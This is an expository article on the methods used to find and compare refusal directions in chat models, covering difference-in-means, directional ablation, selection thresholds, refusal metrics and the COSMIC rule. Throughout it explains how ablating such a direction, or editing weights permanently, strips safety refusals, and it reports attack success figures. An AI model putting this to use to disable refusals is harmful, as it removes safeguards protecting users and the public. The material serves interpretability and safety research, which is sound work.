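# Methodological pitfalls in comparing refusal mechanisms across language models

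## What a comparison of refusal mechanisms measures

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Companies that release chat models, such as Meta with Llama, Alibaba with Qwen and Google with Gemma, train them further to follow instructions and to decline requests for harmful content. Researchers call this second behavior *refusal*. It looks much the same in every model, which answers with an apology or a flat "I cannot". But chat models differ in size, training data and safety training, so two of them could produce the same apology through quite different computations.

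Researchers have mostly compared refusal mechanisms with one method. They run a model on harmful and harmless prompts, compute a direction in its internal activations that separates the two groups, edit the activations along that direction, and count the refusals that remain. Then they do the same with another model and compare the results. Every step involves a decision that a careful researcher could have made differently, and some of those decisions change the outcome, so a finding that two models refuse in similar or different ways depends partly on the method.

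### The residual stream and the chat template

Most chat models are transformers, networks that consist of a stack of layers. At each token position the model keeps a vector of several thousand numbers, which starts out as a representation of the token itself. Each layer then adds to it twice. An attention component brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward network (MLP) processes each position on its own. If $x_i^{(l)}$ is the vector at position $i$ at the start of layer $l$, then, leaving out some details such as normalisation,

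$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}).$$

This running sum is the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that no operation in the residual stream singles out individual coordinates of the vector, so a concept may lie along any direction in the space. Researchers therefore refer to a refusal *direction* rather than a refusal neuron. According to the survey, the idea that concepts correspond to directions is an approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

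Before a chat model receives a user's request, software wraps it in a *chat template*. A marker before the request opens the user's turn, and markers after it close that turn and open the assistant's. The tokens between the end of the request and the start of the answer are the *post-instruction tokens*. They carry no content of their own, but attention lets them gather information from the whole request, and the model computes the first word of its answer at the last of these tokens.

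Post-instruction tokens, which the chat template adds after the user's request, affect how often a model refuses. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave three chat models a standard set of harmful requests with and without these tokens. Removing the tokens lowered the refusal rate from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2 7B, from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2 7B, and from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 8B. The researchers also found that activations at the last token of the request cluster mainly by whether the request is harmful, while activations at the last post-instruction token cluster by whether the model refuses. Two studies that use activations from the same model a few tokens apart can therefore measure different things.

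### From two sets of prompts to a direction

The usual way to find a refusal direction is *difference-in-means*. Researchers collect a *contrast set* of harmful and harmless prompts, record the residual stream at one layer and one token position for each prompt, and average within each group. With $\mu$ for the harmful mean and $\nu$ for the harmless mean,

$$r = \mu - \nu, \qquad \hat{r} = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}.$$

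The length of the vector $r$ is the distance between the two means, and $\hat{r}$ keeps only the direction of $r$. Averaging cancels much of the variation within each group and leaves whatever separates the groups, whether or not it is related to refusal.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, computed $r$ from 128 prompts of each kind at every layer and post-instruction token. For a model with 32 layers and five such tokens, this gives 160 candidate directions, and they kept one.

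Two edits then test what the direction does. *Directional ablation* removes the part of every activation that lies along it:

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top}x.$$

Here $\hat{r}^{\top}x$ is a single number, the extent of $x$ along the direction, and the edit subtracts exactly that much. Arditi and colleagues apply it at all layers and positions, so that no later layer can read the direction; an equivalent change to the weights has the same effect permanently. *Activation addition* adds the full difference instead, at the layer from which $r$ came:

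$$x' = x + r.$$

If ablating a direction stops a model from refusing harmful requests, the model needed that direction to refuse. If adding the direction makes the model refuse harmless requests, the direction is enough to cause refusal. Arditi and colleagues reported both effects across thirteen chat models.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose the residual stream had two coordinates instead of thousands, with the harmful mean at (3, 1) and the harmless mean at (1, 1). The difference $r$ is (2, 0), which points along the first coordinate, so $\hat{r}$ is (1, 0).

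| | Harmful mean | Harmless mean |
|---|---|---|
| Before any edit | (3, 1) | (1, 1) |
| After ablation | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| After activation addition | (5, 1) | (3, 1) |

Addition moves the harmless mean to where the harmful mean was. Ablation sets the first coordinate to zero for both groups, which moves the harmful mean by 3 and the harmless mean by 1, so neither group ends up where harmless prompts normally are.

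Now take another model, with its harmful mean at (12, 1) and its harmless mean at (10, 1). The difference is again (2, 0), and difference-in-means cannot tell the two models apart. Ablation, however, moves this model's harmless activations by 10 instead of 1. One model may come through the edit unharmed while the other starts to write nonsense, although their refusal directions are identical. (An affine correction, the subject of *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024), restores the harmless mean's value where ablation leaves a zero.)

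### Three claims inside "universal"

Papers and tool documentation sometimes call refusal directions universal. The word can refer to at least three claims, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

The most modest claim is that the same procedure works on every model. To support it, researchers need to fix the procedure before they see results, run it on models that they did not pick for their results, compare it with a random direction of the same size, and report the failures. Even if the procedure works on every model, the direction and its depth can differ between models. Depth varied widely across the thirteen models. Arditi and colleagues took the direction from layer 21 of Llama 2 70B and layer 62 of Qwen 72B, although both models have 80 layers.

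When ablation fails to lower refusal, the reason is also hard to identify. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha et al., 2026) applied one procedure to five model families. Ablation lowered refusal of harmful prompts in Command R and, more weakly, in Mistral and Llama, but raised it in Qwen and Gemma. However, the procedure selected each layer by the length of the difference vector, without testing which layer's direction controlled refusal best. Only Command R's direction passed the check that ablation leaves behaviour on harmless prompts roughly unchanged. The differences between families could come from the models or from the layer selection rule.

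A stronger claim is that the directions share their geometry, or at least sit at the same relative depth (the layer number divided by the total number of layers). Comparing relative depths assumes that equal fractions are equivalent places in different models. Some studies build this assumption into their method. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), for example, extracts directions at 0.36, 0.625 and 0.75 of each model's depth. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this assumption. Its twelve models came from one data recipe, with three pretraining runs and four post-training seeds for each. No single combination of layer and position passed the selection filters in all twelve, and the best one passed in five.

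Directions are even harder to compare, because two models do not share a coordinate system. If the model in the worked example stored its two coordinates in the opposite order, its refusal direction would change from (2, 0) to (0, 2), at a right angle to the original, although the computation would be the same. Real models often differ in their number of dimensions as well. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) point out in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that researchers need a map between two models' spaces before they can use a direction from one in the other. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that a direction from a diffusion language model, which does not write its text strictly from left to right, had no effect in an ordinary left-to-right model, and concludes that the direction is model-specific. Such a failed transfer is evidence against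 shared geometry only if researchers have first mapped one model's space to the other's.

Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) note in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* that a flexible map between models can construct the target model's refusal direction by itself, whatever the source model contains. They therefore allowed only a rotation, which can turn a space but not reshape it. They compared transformers with models that pass information along the text without attention. After the rotation, a harm detector from one model separated harmful from harmless prompts in another almost as well as the target's own detector did. When they fitted the rotation on mismatched prompts, the detector fell below chance. Removing the transferred direction raised attack success about as much as removing the target's native direction, while removing a random direction did not.

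This is good evidence, but its strength depends heavily on which data were used to fit the rotation, because some rotation can always map a given direction onto any other of the same length. Bosco and Srinivasan fitted theirs on harmful and harmless prompts, whereas Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps on neutral text. In Sadeghi and Becker's tests, a transferred detector kept 81–91% of its above-chance performance. A transferred difference-in-means vector kept a smaller share of its effect on behaviour in 11 of 12 comparisons, though nine of the twelve were inconclusive by their own criteria. They tested truthfulness and sentiment, so the result may not carry over to refusal, but it suggests that a direction for detecting a concept can transfer between models better than one for changing behaviour.

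The lengths of difference vectors also can't be compared across models without some form of normalization, because activation scales can differ widely. Sadeghi and Becker found that the average variance per dimension within a group of prompts was about 0.01 in Llama and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) divides each difference vector by the average size of the activations at its layer before comparing models.

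The third claim, about behaviour, is that the same kinds of prompt trigger refusal in every model. Researchers can test it without activations by giving every model the same prompts before any edit. They should report results for each kind of request and ideally for each prompt, because two models can each refuse 50 of 100 prompts and have none in common. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) compared 16 models on harmless tasks in which the prompt assigned the model a persona. Mistaken refusals fell sharply from earlier to later Llama models, and Llama 3.2 3B had none, while Gemma 2 refused far more often than the first Gemma. Arditi and colleagues' procedure worked on thirteen models, including Llama 2 and Llama 3, so the same procedure can evidently work on models with different refusal triggers. Refusal is not necessarily one thing even within a single model, since *There Is More to Refusal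 in Large Language Models* (2026) extracted clearly different directions for different kinds of refusal.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* distinguishes *weak universality*, in which models converge on the same algorithms, from *strong universality*, in which their internal representations also converge. It finds recurring patterns that support the weak form but less support for the strong form. Evidence for the strong form usually relies on similarity measures that recent studies found fragile. A procedure that works on every model doesn't establish either form, because it shows only that each model has some direction the procedure can find.

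### Five points of choice

Researchers comparing refusal mechanisms collect a model's activations on a set of prompts, derive a direction from those activations, use it to edit the model, tally the edited model's answers, and draw a conclusion from the tally. They make a consequential choice at five points in this process.

| Choice | How it can make models look too alike | How it can make models look too different |
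|---|---|---|
| Contrast set | An accidental difference between the two groups of prompts, such as topic, yields a similar direction in every model. | Prompts that one model refuses and another mostly answers yield a refusal direction in one and something else in the other. |
| Layer and token position | A search that keeps whichever candidate works best finds one in every model and hides how far apart they lie. | A site that researchers fix in advance can suit one model and miss the place where another forms its refusal. |
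| Refusal scoring | A list of refusal phrases gives every edited model a low count once the phrases vanish, even if the answers are evasive or useless. | The same list catches one model's stock apology and misses another's freer wording. |
| Coherence check | Without a check, a model that the edit has broken counts as a model that no longer refuses. | A strict limit on damage forces a weaker edit on some models, and the refusals that remain look like resistance. |
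| Models reported | Authors who leave out the failures present a sample in which the edit always works. | A single pair of models, with one run each, can turn run-to-run variance into a difference between models. |

The estimation method can have a large effect even within one model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared six estimates of a refusal direction in one small model, where refusal meant declining questions that the model could not answer. The estimates fell into two groups, depending on whether they came from the activations or from the effect on the output. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, from 0 for a right angle to 1 for the same direction. It was 0.33 to 0.64 within the groups but only 0.09 to 0.27 between them, against a chance level of about 0.02. If two defensible methods can give such different directions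 for one model, a similar gap between two models is weak evidence that the models differ.

Scoring can introduce an apparent difference between old and new models. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined 144 bare refusals from GPT-4o and found that 72% were identical. Llama 3.1 8B also had a stock phrase, whereas newer models varied their wording and gave reasons. A phrase list written for the older style would probably undercount refusals in the newer one. Gupta and colleagues avoided this problem by giving a judge model both the request and the answer. They also did not interpret any condition in which a quarter or more of the output was degenerate text.

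The choices also multiply, so even two reasonable options at each of the five points give 32 different comparisons, and a published verdict may rest on one of them. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that the evidence for circuits (the parts of a network that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour) did not hold up under a different but equally defensible analysis. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, similarly concluded that an audit of edits that remove refusal can reach the opposite result from another if it relies on one pair of models, one method or one source of prompts.

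## Thirteen chat models, one procedure

The claim that a single direction controls refusal first appeared in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) posted on the AI Alignment Forum on 27 April 2024 as a preview of their paper. The paper followed as a preprint in June and appeared at the NeurIPS conference later that year.

Other researchers adopted both the claim and the procedure, often with the same numerical thresholds. A bias in the procedure can therefore affect several studies that seem to confirm one another.

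### Models and prompts

The paper's 13 chat models come from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and range from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Several are the same design in different sizes, so success on all 13 is weaker evidence than it would be if the models were unrelated.

Arditi and colleagues computed candidate directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, then used another 32 of each to choose among the candidates. The harmful prompts came from four public collections (AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct, TDC2023 and HarmBench), and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. The team then tested the chosen direction on held-out prompts.

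The held-out test is important because the search is large and the validation set is small. An 80-layer model with five post-instruction tokens has 400 candidates, and the one that scores best on 32 validation prompts will probably look somewhat better than it is. Held-out prompts correct for this in the reported refusal rates, but the reported layer and token are still the ones that happened to score best on those 32 prompts.

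The main strength of the design is that nearly everything else stayed the same across models. The two exceptions were the chat template, which determines how many post-instruction tokens there are to search, and the list of tokens that count as the start of a refusal.

### Scoring a refusal from its first token

Having a model write out full answers for every candidate would be slow. With 400 candidates and 32 harmful prompts, ablation alone would require 12,800 answers. Arditi and colleagues used a shortcut, the refusal metric. They ran the model once on each prompt and read off its probabilities for the first token of the answer. If $R$ is the set of tokens that usually open a refusal and $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$, then

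$$\text{refusal metric} = \log \frac{\sum_{t \in R} p_t}{1 - \sum_{t \in R} p_t}.$$

This is the log-odds that the first token belongs to $R$, so it is zero when the refusal tokens have half of the probability, positive when they have more and negative when they have less.

A metric of this kind can detect a shift in a model's tendency to refuse before any answer changes. *Steering to Say No* (2026) uses it for that reason. The paper describes a method that makes vision-language models, which take images as well as text, refuse questions outside a chosen subject. In every model and subject tested, questions outside the subject scored much higher on the metric than questions within it.

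The metric's weak point is the choice of $R$. Arditi and colleagues chose the tokens by hand for each family, based on the phrases that its models usually use to begin a refusal. *COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) gives "I" and "As" as examples of such tokens. These sets are very small, and the metric can be badly wrong if a model also begins refusals another way.

Suppose a model has a 0.55 probability of beginning its answer to a harmful request with "I" (as in "I cannot help with that") and a 0.35 probability of beginning it with "Sorry". After an edit to the model, these probabilities are 0.05 and 0.80. The numbers are invented, and for simplicity every answer that begins with either word is a refusal.

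| | "I" | "Sorry" | Any other token | Metric with $R$ = {I} | Metric with $R$ = {I, Sorry} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2.20 |
| After the edit | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.15 | −2.94 | 1.73 |

The edit mostly changed the wording of the apology, and the probability of a refusal fell only from 0.90 to 0.85. With both tokens in the set, the metric reflects this small change, falling from 2.20 to 1.73. With "I" alone in the set, it falls from 0.20 to −2.94, which makes the edit look much more successful than it was.

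A second model might always refuse with "I", and an edit might lower its probability of doing so from 0.90 to 0.05. With $R$ = {I}, both models score −2.94 after their edits, although the second now answers almost every harmful request and the first still refuses 85% of the time.

The score can also be too high. Siu and colleagues point out that "I" can open a helpful answer ("I can do that!") and that a refusal can begin with a harmless word ("Here's why I cannot help"). A model that usually starts helpful answers with "I" will have a high score even when it refuses nothing.

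A study can avoid hand-picking tokens for each model family by using the same set for every model. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) does this with eight refusal tokens (such as "I", "Sorry" and "cannot") and eight compliance tokens (such as "Sure" and "Here"). The paper also repeats its measurement with 16 control sets of the same size, eight random and eight matched to the original tokens on how strongly the model's output layer weights them. If the refusal tokens don't give a larger result than the controls, the measurement is not specific to refusal.

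A common set makes the calculation the same for all models, but it may not be equally accurate for each. For example, the eight refusal tokens don't include "As", so the set would miss some refusals from a model that often begins with "As an AI". A hand-picked set fits each model better, but refusal is then measured differently in each family. The control sets help in either case. It would also help to read a sample of each model's unedited refusals and report the share that begin with a token in $R$, a check rarely reported for the later pipelines.

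Arditi and colleagues also used the metric to filter prompts, discarding harmful prompts that the model seemed likely to answer and harmless prompts that it seemed likely to refuse. Without this filter, the harmful average could include many requests that the model doesn't refuse. Filtering matches the contrast set to each model's behaviour, unlike using a fixed list of prompts.

But an incomplete token set distorts the filter too. If the model in the example had started with "I" with probability 0.45 instead of 0.55, its metric with $R$ = {I} would have been −0.20, and the filter would have removed a harmful prompt that the model refuses 80% of the time. The remaining prompts would then be those that trigger one particular apology. Filtering may also leave two models with different prompts, so a difference between their directions could come from the prompts as well as from the models.

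### Choosing one candidate

Arditi and colleagues gave each candidate vector three scores on the validation prompts.

- The *bypass score* is the average refusal metric on harmful prompts while the researchers ablate the candidate direction. A low score means that the model has mostly stopped opening with refusal tokens.
- The *induce score* is the average refusal metric on harmless prompts while they add the candidate vector to the activations. A high score means that the model now tends to refuse requests it would normally answer.
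- The *KL score* measures how far ablation shifts the model's first-token probabilities on harmless prompts, where a good edit should change little.

They then discarded every candidate with an induce score of zero or less, a KL score of 0.1 or more, or a layer in the last fifth of the model. From the rest, they took the one with the lowest bypass score.

The induce filter rules out directions that the model may need in order to refuse but that don't cause refusal when added. Without it, the search might choose a direction whose removal stops refusals for an unrelated reason, such as the model no longer being able to process the request properly.

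The KL filter removes candidates that do too much damage. For a probability distribution $p$ before the edit and $q$ after it, the divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p_t \log \frac{p_t}{q_t}.$$

If a model is evenly split between two first tokens, an edit that shifts the split to about 71–29 has a divergence of roughly 0.1, so an edit at the limit can noticeably change how an answer begins. On most harmless prompts, though, the model is surer of its first word. The score covers only the first token and is weak evidence about the rest of the answer. Young applied the same limit of 0.1 to edits of newer models and found that it did not bound the loss of capability.

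The depth filter compensates for a weakness of the refusal metric. Near the end of a model, the residual stream increasingly represents the next word the model will write, so a direction taken from there might only represent the token "I". Ablating it would stop the model from starting with "I" and produce an excellent bypass score, even if the model still refused in other words. Arditi and colleagues wanted a direction that represents refusal more abstractly, and excluding the last fifth of the layers makes the search less likely to select a direction for a single token. The filter does not rule this out, because models may not all shift from representing concepts to representing words at the same relative depth.

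An invented model with 40 layers shows how much the filters can influence the result. Suppose that only four candidates are worth considering.

| Candidate | Layer | Bypass score | Induce score | KL score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | −3.1 | 1.4 | 0.05 | Chosen |
| B | 18 | −6.0 | 2.2 | 0.13 | Discarded: too much damage |
| C | 25 | −4.2 | −0.3 | 0.04 | Discarded: does not induce refusal |
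| D | 34 | −7.5 | 3.0 | 0.02 | Discarded: too close to the output |

The procedure chooses A, which has the weakest bypass score of the four. With a KL limit of 0.15, it would have chosen B, and the reported location would have moved from 30% to 45% of the model's depth even though the model was the same. When a paper reports that refusal is located at a much deeper layer in one model than in another, it helps to know which candidates came second and why the search rejected them.

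The induce filter also builds part of the single-direction claim into the search, because the procedure considers only directions that both suppress and cause refusal. If a model used one direction to recognise a harmful request and another to produce the apology, the search would return either a compromise between the two or nothing. Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmfulness and refusal are most visible at different tokens suggests that this is a real possibility.

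Later work has reused these rules. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) applies the selection algorithm, with all three thresholds unchanged, to models compressed to run more efficiently. Siu and colleagues replaced the token-based scores but kept the limits on KL divergence and late layers. They also describe the original thresholds as manually defined, which is fair. Zero is a natural cut-off for the induce score because refusal is more likely than not above it, but 0.1 and 0.8 have no such justification, and slightly different values would have been equally defensible.

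### Where the thirteen directions lay

The search found a usable candidate in all thirteen models, at depths from 26% (Llama 2 70B) to 78% (Qwen 72B).

The token position of the chosen direction also varied among the last, second-to-last and fifth-to-last tokens of the template. These positions are not equivalent across families, because the fifth-to-last token may be a line break in one template and the marker that closes the user's turn in another.

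*SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) selects the layer in the same way but considers only the last token, on the grounds that refusal is first expressed there. If the full search found a model's best direction five tokens before the end, the last-token search must give a different direction. Studies using the two procedures could therefore reach different conclusions about that model even if their data agreed.

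The scores of the chosen directions are as informative as their locations. Three of the thirteen models came close to a threshold.

| Model | Score of the chosen direction | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Induce score 0.126 | Above 0 |
| Llama 2 13B | KL score 0.092 | Below 0.1 |
| Qwen 72B | Layer 62 of 80 | Below layer 64 |

A log-odds of 0.126 corresponds to a probability of about 53%. Adding the direction to Llama 3 70B therefore made it, on average, only slightly more likely than not to open with a refusal token on a harmless prompt. This is weak evidence that the direction is sufficient to cause refusal in that model. Llama 3 70B may still have a better direction for this purpose, because the procedure minimises the bypass score and might have passed over a candidate with a much higher induce score but a slightly higher bypass score.

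In Llama 2 13B, a KL limit of 0.09 would have excluded the winning direction, and the search would have selected another, possibly in a different layer. Qwen 72B's direction came from layer 62, counting from zero, and the procedure allows none deeper than layer 63. The bypass score may well have kept improving in deeper layers. If so, the depth of 78% reflects the cut-off as much as the model.

This doesn't make the results for these models wrong, because even a direction that barely passed the filters had to work on held-out prompts in the final test. But the summary "it works in all thirteen" leaves out how narrowly each model's direction passed. With slightly stricter thresholds, the same data might have given a different location in two or three models, and perhaps a failure in one.

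Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) report a more extreme case in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. When they ran the selection algorithm on Qwen 2.5 7B with a larger set of prompts, only one combination of layer and token passed the filters. In many of their models, especially the Qwen 2.5 family, most candidates did too much damage by the KL measure. Still, the one that passed in Qwen 2.5 7B raised attack success (the rate at which a judge model found compliance with harmful requests) from 9.1% to 69.2% on JailbreakBench, a standard set of such requests.

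A search in which one candidate passes the filters can lead to the same entry in a results table as a search in which fifty pass. Reporting the number that pass would give readers much more information about how similar two models are, and researchers already have that number when they run the procedure. It should still be interpreted with some care, because a model with more layers or a longer template starts with more candidates.

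### The system prompt changes the ranking

Arditi and colleagues also made the edit permanent by changing the models' weights, and measured attack success on 159 test prompts from HarmBench. Many chat models come with a default *system prompt*, a text placed before the conversation with instructions for how the model should behave. Llama 2's default includes instructions to be helpful but also to avoid harmful content. Arditi and colleagues tested the edited models with and without these prompts.

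| Attack success after the edit | Default system prompt | No system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |

With the default system prompts, the edit seems to work on Qwen and mostly fail on Llama 2. A researcher who ran only this condition could reasonably conclude that Llama 2's refusal is more robust or more widely distributed, and might start looking for a second direction. Without system prompts, the ranking reverses and the gap shrinks from 57 points to 5, or eight answers out of 159. That difference is too small to separate the two models, so a researcher who ran only this condition would conclude that they are equally easy to edit.

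Across twelve system prompts, attack success averaged 30.0% for Llama 2 7B, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, and 76.7% for Qwen 7B, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. The main difference between the models is that the system prompt strongly affects the edited Llama 2 but only weakly affects the edited Qwen. Llama 2's result under one prompt is therefore a poor guide to its result under another.

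There are at least two plausible explanations. The edited Llama 2 might decline requests by following the system prompt's instruction to avoid harmful content, as it would follow an instruction to answer in French, since the edit leaves ordinary instruction-following intact. Alternatively, the system prompt might change the activations enough that the direction no longer captures refusal well. If the first explanation is right, the single-direction claim holds for trained refusal but not for refusal on instruction. If the second is right, the claim holds only in the context from which the direction was extracted. Attack success rates can't show which is right. A better test would be to extract a new direction with the system prompt in place and see whether ablating it restores the effect.

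Research groups handle system prompts differently, which complicates comparisons between papers. Siu and colleagues evaluated all their models without a system prompt. Wollschläger and colleagues used each model's default chat template, which for some models can include a system prompt from the developer. Anyone comparing one model's figure from the first paper with another model's figure from the second could mistake a difference in set-up for a difference in refusal.

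### An existence proof

Arditi and colleagues accurately describe their result as an existence proof that these models contain a refusal direction, and they acknowledge that their method of extracting it relies on heuristics. In each of the thirteen models, they found at least one direction that passed both the ablation test and the addition test. Because they edited the activations and observed the behaviour change, their evidence is causal, and so considerably stronger than a finding that harmful and harmless prompts look different inside a model. Their tests of capability and text quality also suggest that the models mostly kept working. They supplemented the phrase counts with a judge model, although some completions remained ambiguous.

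The procedure searches for a good direction in each model separately, so the result does not show that the models share a location or a geometry. To show a shared location, researchers would need to choose a layer using some of the models and then find that it works in the others. The chosen layers vary widely in depth, which gives little reason to expect that it would.

The phrase "a single direction" is also ambiguous. It can mean that one direction is enough to control refusal, or that only one direction controls it. The experiments support the first reading but were not designed to test the second.

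Later work has mostly contested the second reading. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for refusal directions by gradient descent, which improves a candidate in small steps, instead of by subtracting averages. In Qwen 2.5 7B, ablating their direction gave an attack success rate of 69.3% on JailbreakBench, against 69.2% for difference-in-means. It lowered the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, from 63.1 to 60.0, while difference-in-means lowered it to 58.7. The team also found *concept cones*, regions of the activation space in which every direction controls refusal. If many directions control refusal, the one that the original search returns depends partly on its filters. The team used the same selection algorithm to pick their final directions, which makes the comparison with the older method fairer but means that their critique also depends on the original thresholds.

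*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports that steering along four distinct directions produces refusals in four different styles. But Young's review of the field includes a study in which distinct refusal directions produced nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, and another in which a single dimension was enough to steer refusals on safety grounds. Young concludes that a multi-dimensional representation of refusal does not prove that several directions are necessary to remove it. Likewise, removing refusal with one direction does not prove that the model represents it in one dimension.

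Young still used difference-in-means as a baseline in 2026, and found that most of its successors try to limit the side effects of the edit but keep the assumption that refusal is one-dimensional. Results from training challenge that assumption more directly. According to Young's review, one group trained Llama 3 8B to keep refusing while they ablated its refusal feature, and the success rate of this attack fell from 53% to 10%. Whether ablating one direction is enough to switch off refusal can therefore depend on how a model was trained, and can change with further training.

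## Choosing layer and token position without refusal phrases

Siu and colleagues designed COSMIC (Cosine Similarity Metrics for Inversion of Concepts) to select a refusal direction without the hand-picked refusal tokens that Arditi and colleagues' rule uses. Both methods take candidates from difference-in-means and test them by ablation and addition, but COSMIC scores each candidate by its effect on the model's activations instead of its output. Running both on the same models therefore shows how much the reported layer and token position depend on the selection rule.

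### The similarity score

Siu and colleagues computed candidate directions at every layer for each of the last five post-instruction tokens, using 180 harmful and 180 harmless prompts. They then scored the candidates on another 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.

1. At every layer, they compare the model's activations on harmful and harmless training prompts, and keep the tenth of layers where the cosine similarity is lowest. These layers serve as measuring points.
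2. They run the unedited model on the validation prompts and record the residual stream at the measuring points, at the first output token. Averaging gives $a$ for harmless prompts and $b$ for harmful ones.
3. For each candidate, they run the harmless prompts again with the candidate added, which gives $a_+$, and the harmful prompts with the candidate ablated, which gives $b_-$.
4. They compute two similarities and keep the candidate with the highest sum.

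$$S_{\text{refuse}} = \cos(a_+, b), \qquad S_{\text{comply}} = \cos(a, b_-)$$

$S_{\text{refuse}}$ is high if adding the candidate makes the activations for harmless prompts resemble those for prompts the model refuses. $S_{\text{comply}}$ is high if ablating the candidate makes the activations for harmful prompts resemble those for prompts the model answers. A perfect candidate would score 2.

An edit can score high without changing much. An edit that changes nothing scores twice the similarity between $a$ and $b$, and that similarity may already be close to 1. The rows below illustrate this with the two-dimensional example from the first section. The candidate is (2, 0) in every row, and for simplicity the edit and the measurement happen at the same layer.

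| Harmless mean | Harmful mean | Score of the candidate | Score of an edit that changes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (2, 1) | 2.00 | 0.89 |
| (1, 1) | (3, 1) | 1.71 | 1.79 |
| (10, 1) | (12, 1) | 1.10 | 2.00 |

In the last row, a useless edit easily beats the correct one because ablation moves the harmful mean far past the harmless one. The affine correction, which restores the harmless value, would score 2 in every row. Measuring only where the similarity is lowest reduces this risk, but it can't help much if the two groups are nearly parallel at every layer. Siu and colleagues observed abnormally high similarity in Gemma 2 27B, the model on which their rule failed most clearly.

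The modified selection rule keeps Arditi and colleagues' limits on late layers and KL divergence, drops the requirement that a direction induce refusal, and adds a filter for the last token. In Llama 3.1 70B, the scores for the other four positions peaked between layers 25 and 35, but the score for the last token rose sharply in deeper layers. The last token comes right before the first output token, where the score is measured, so an edit there can change the score without changing whether the model refuses. The filter removes last-token candidates from layers deeper than the typical peak of the other four positions.

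COSMIC relies on other assumptions instead of a list of refusal phrases. Siu and colleagues acknowledge that keeping a tenth of the layers is a heuristic that may not suit every model.

### Two rules on eight models

Siu and colleagues tested eight chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They combined the selection rules with either plain ablation, which removes the direction at every layer, or an affine edit, which acts only at the layer the direction came from. The table gives the selected layer, with the token position in brackets (−1 is the last token).

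| Model | Token-based rule, plain ablation | COSMIC, plain ablation | COSMIC, affine edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 (−5) | 25 (−5) | 32 (−1) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 (−5) | 10 (−5) | 14 (−2) |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 (−5) | 11 (−1) | 12 (−1) |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 50 (−3) | 49 (−3) | 57 (−1) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15 (−1) | 15 (−1) | 19 (−4) |
| Gemma 2 27B | None | 0 (−4) | 21 (−2) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 23 (−1) | 23 (−2) | 24 (−2) |
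| Gemma 7B | 14 (−1) | 14 (−4) | 18 (−1) |

With plain ablation, both rules produced a selection for seven models. The selected layers never differ by more than one, but the token positions differ in three of the seven models. Siu and colleagues describe COSMIC's results as generally competitive with the token-based rule and occasionally worse. These results are decent evidence that the layers selected by the token-based rule aren't an artefact of the refusal phrases, although the rules share their candidates and two filters, so they could share a bias.

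Changing the edit has a larger effect on the chosen layer than changing the score. For plain ablation on Llama 3.1 70B, both rules select a direction at layer 25 (31% of the model's depth). For the affine edit, COSMIC selects layer 32 (40%) and the token-based rule selects layer 41 (51%). If one paper reported 31% for one model and another reported 51% for a different model, a reader could easily mistake the gap for a difference in how the two models refuse.

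The choice of edit can also reverse how models rank by attack success. With COSMIC and plain ablation, attack success was about 88% in Qwen 2.5 72B and 62% in Llama 3.1 8B. With the affine edit, it was 57% in Qwen and 84% in Llama.

On Gemma 2 27B, the token-based search found no acceptable direction, while COSMIC returned layer 0. At layer 0, the residual stream at a template token contains only that token's embedding, which is the same for every request, so the difference between the harmful and harmless means should be zero apart from rounding. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* treats layer 0 as undefined in its maps. COSMIC probably selected an edit that does almost nothing, which scores well when the harmful and harmless activations are nearly parallel. Attack success with this direction was 0%. A rule that takes the highest score always returns a location,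 so a table of locations alone would suggest that Gemma 2 27B refuses unusually early.

### Models that refuse everything or almost nothing

COSMIC has a clearer advantage when output tokens carry no information. Siu and colleagues gave six models a system prompt that ordered them to answer every message with the same refusal. The token-based rule can't work in this setting, because the model refuses harmless prompts too. In one condition, they added the system prompt only to the validation prompts, so it could affect the selection but not the candidate directions. In the other, they also added it to the training prompts. They then tested the selected directions without it.

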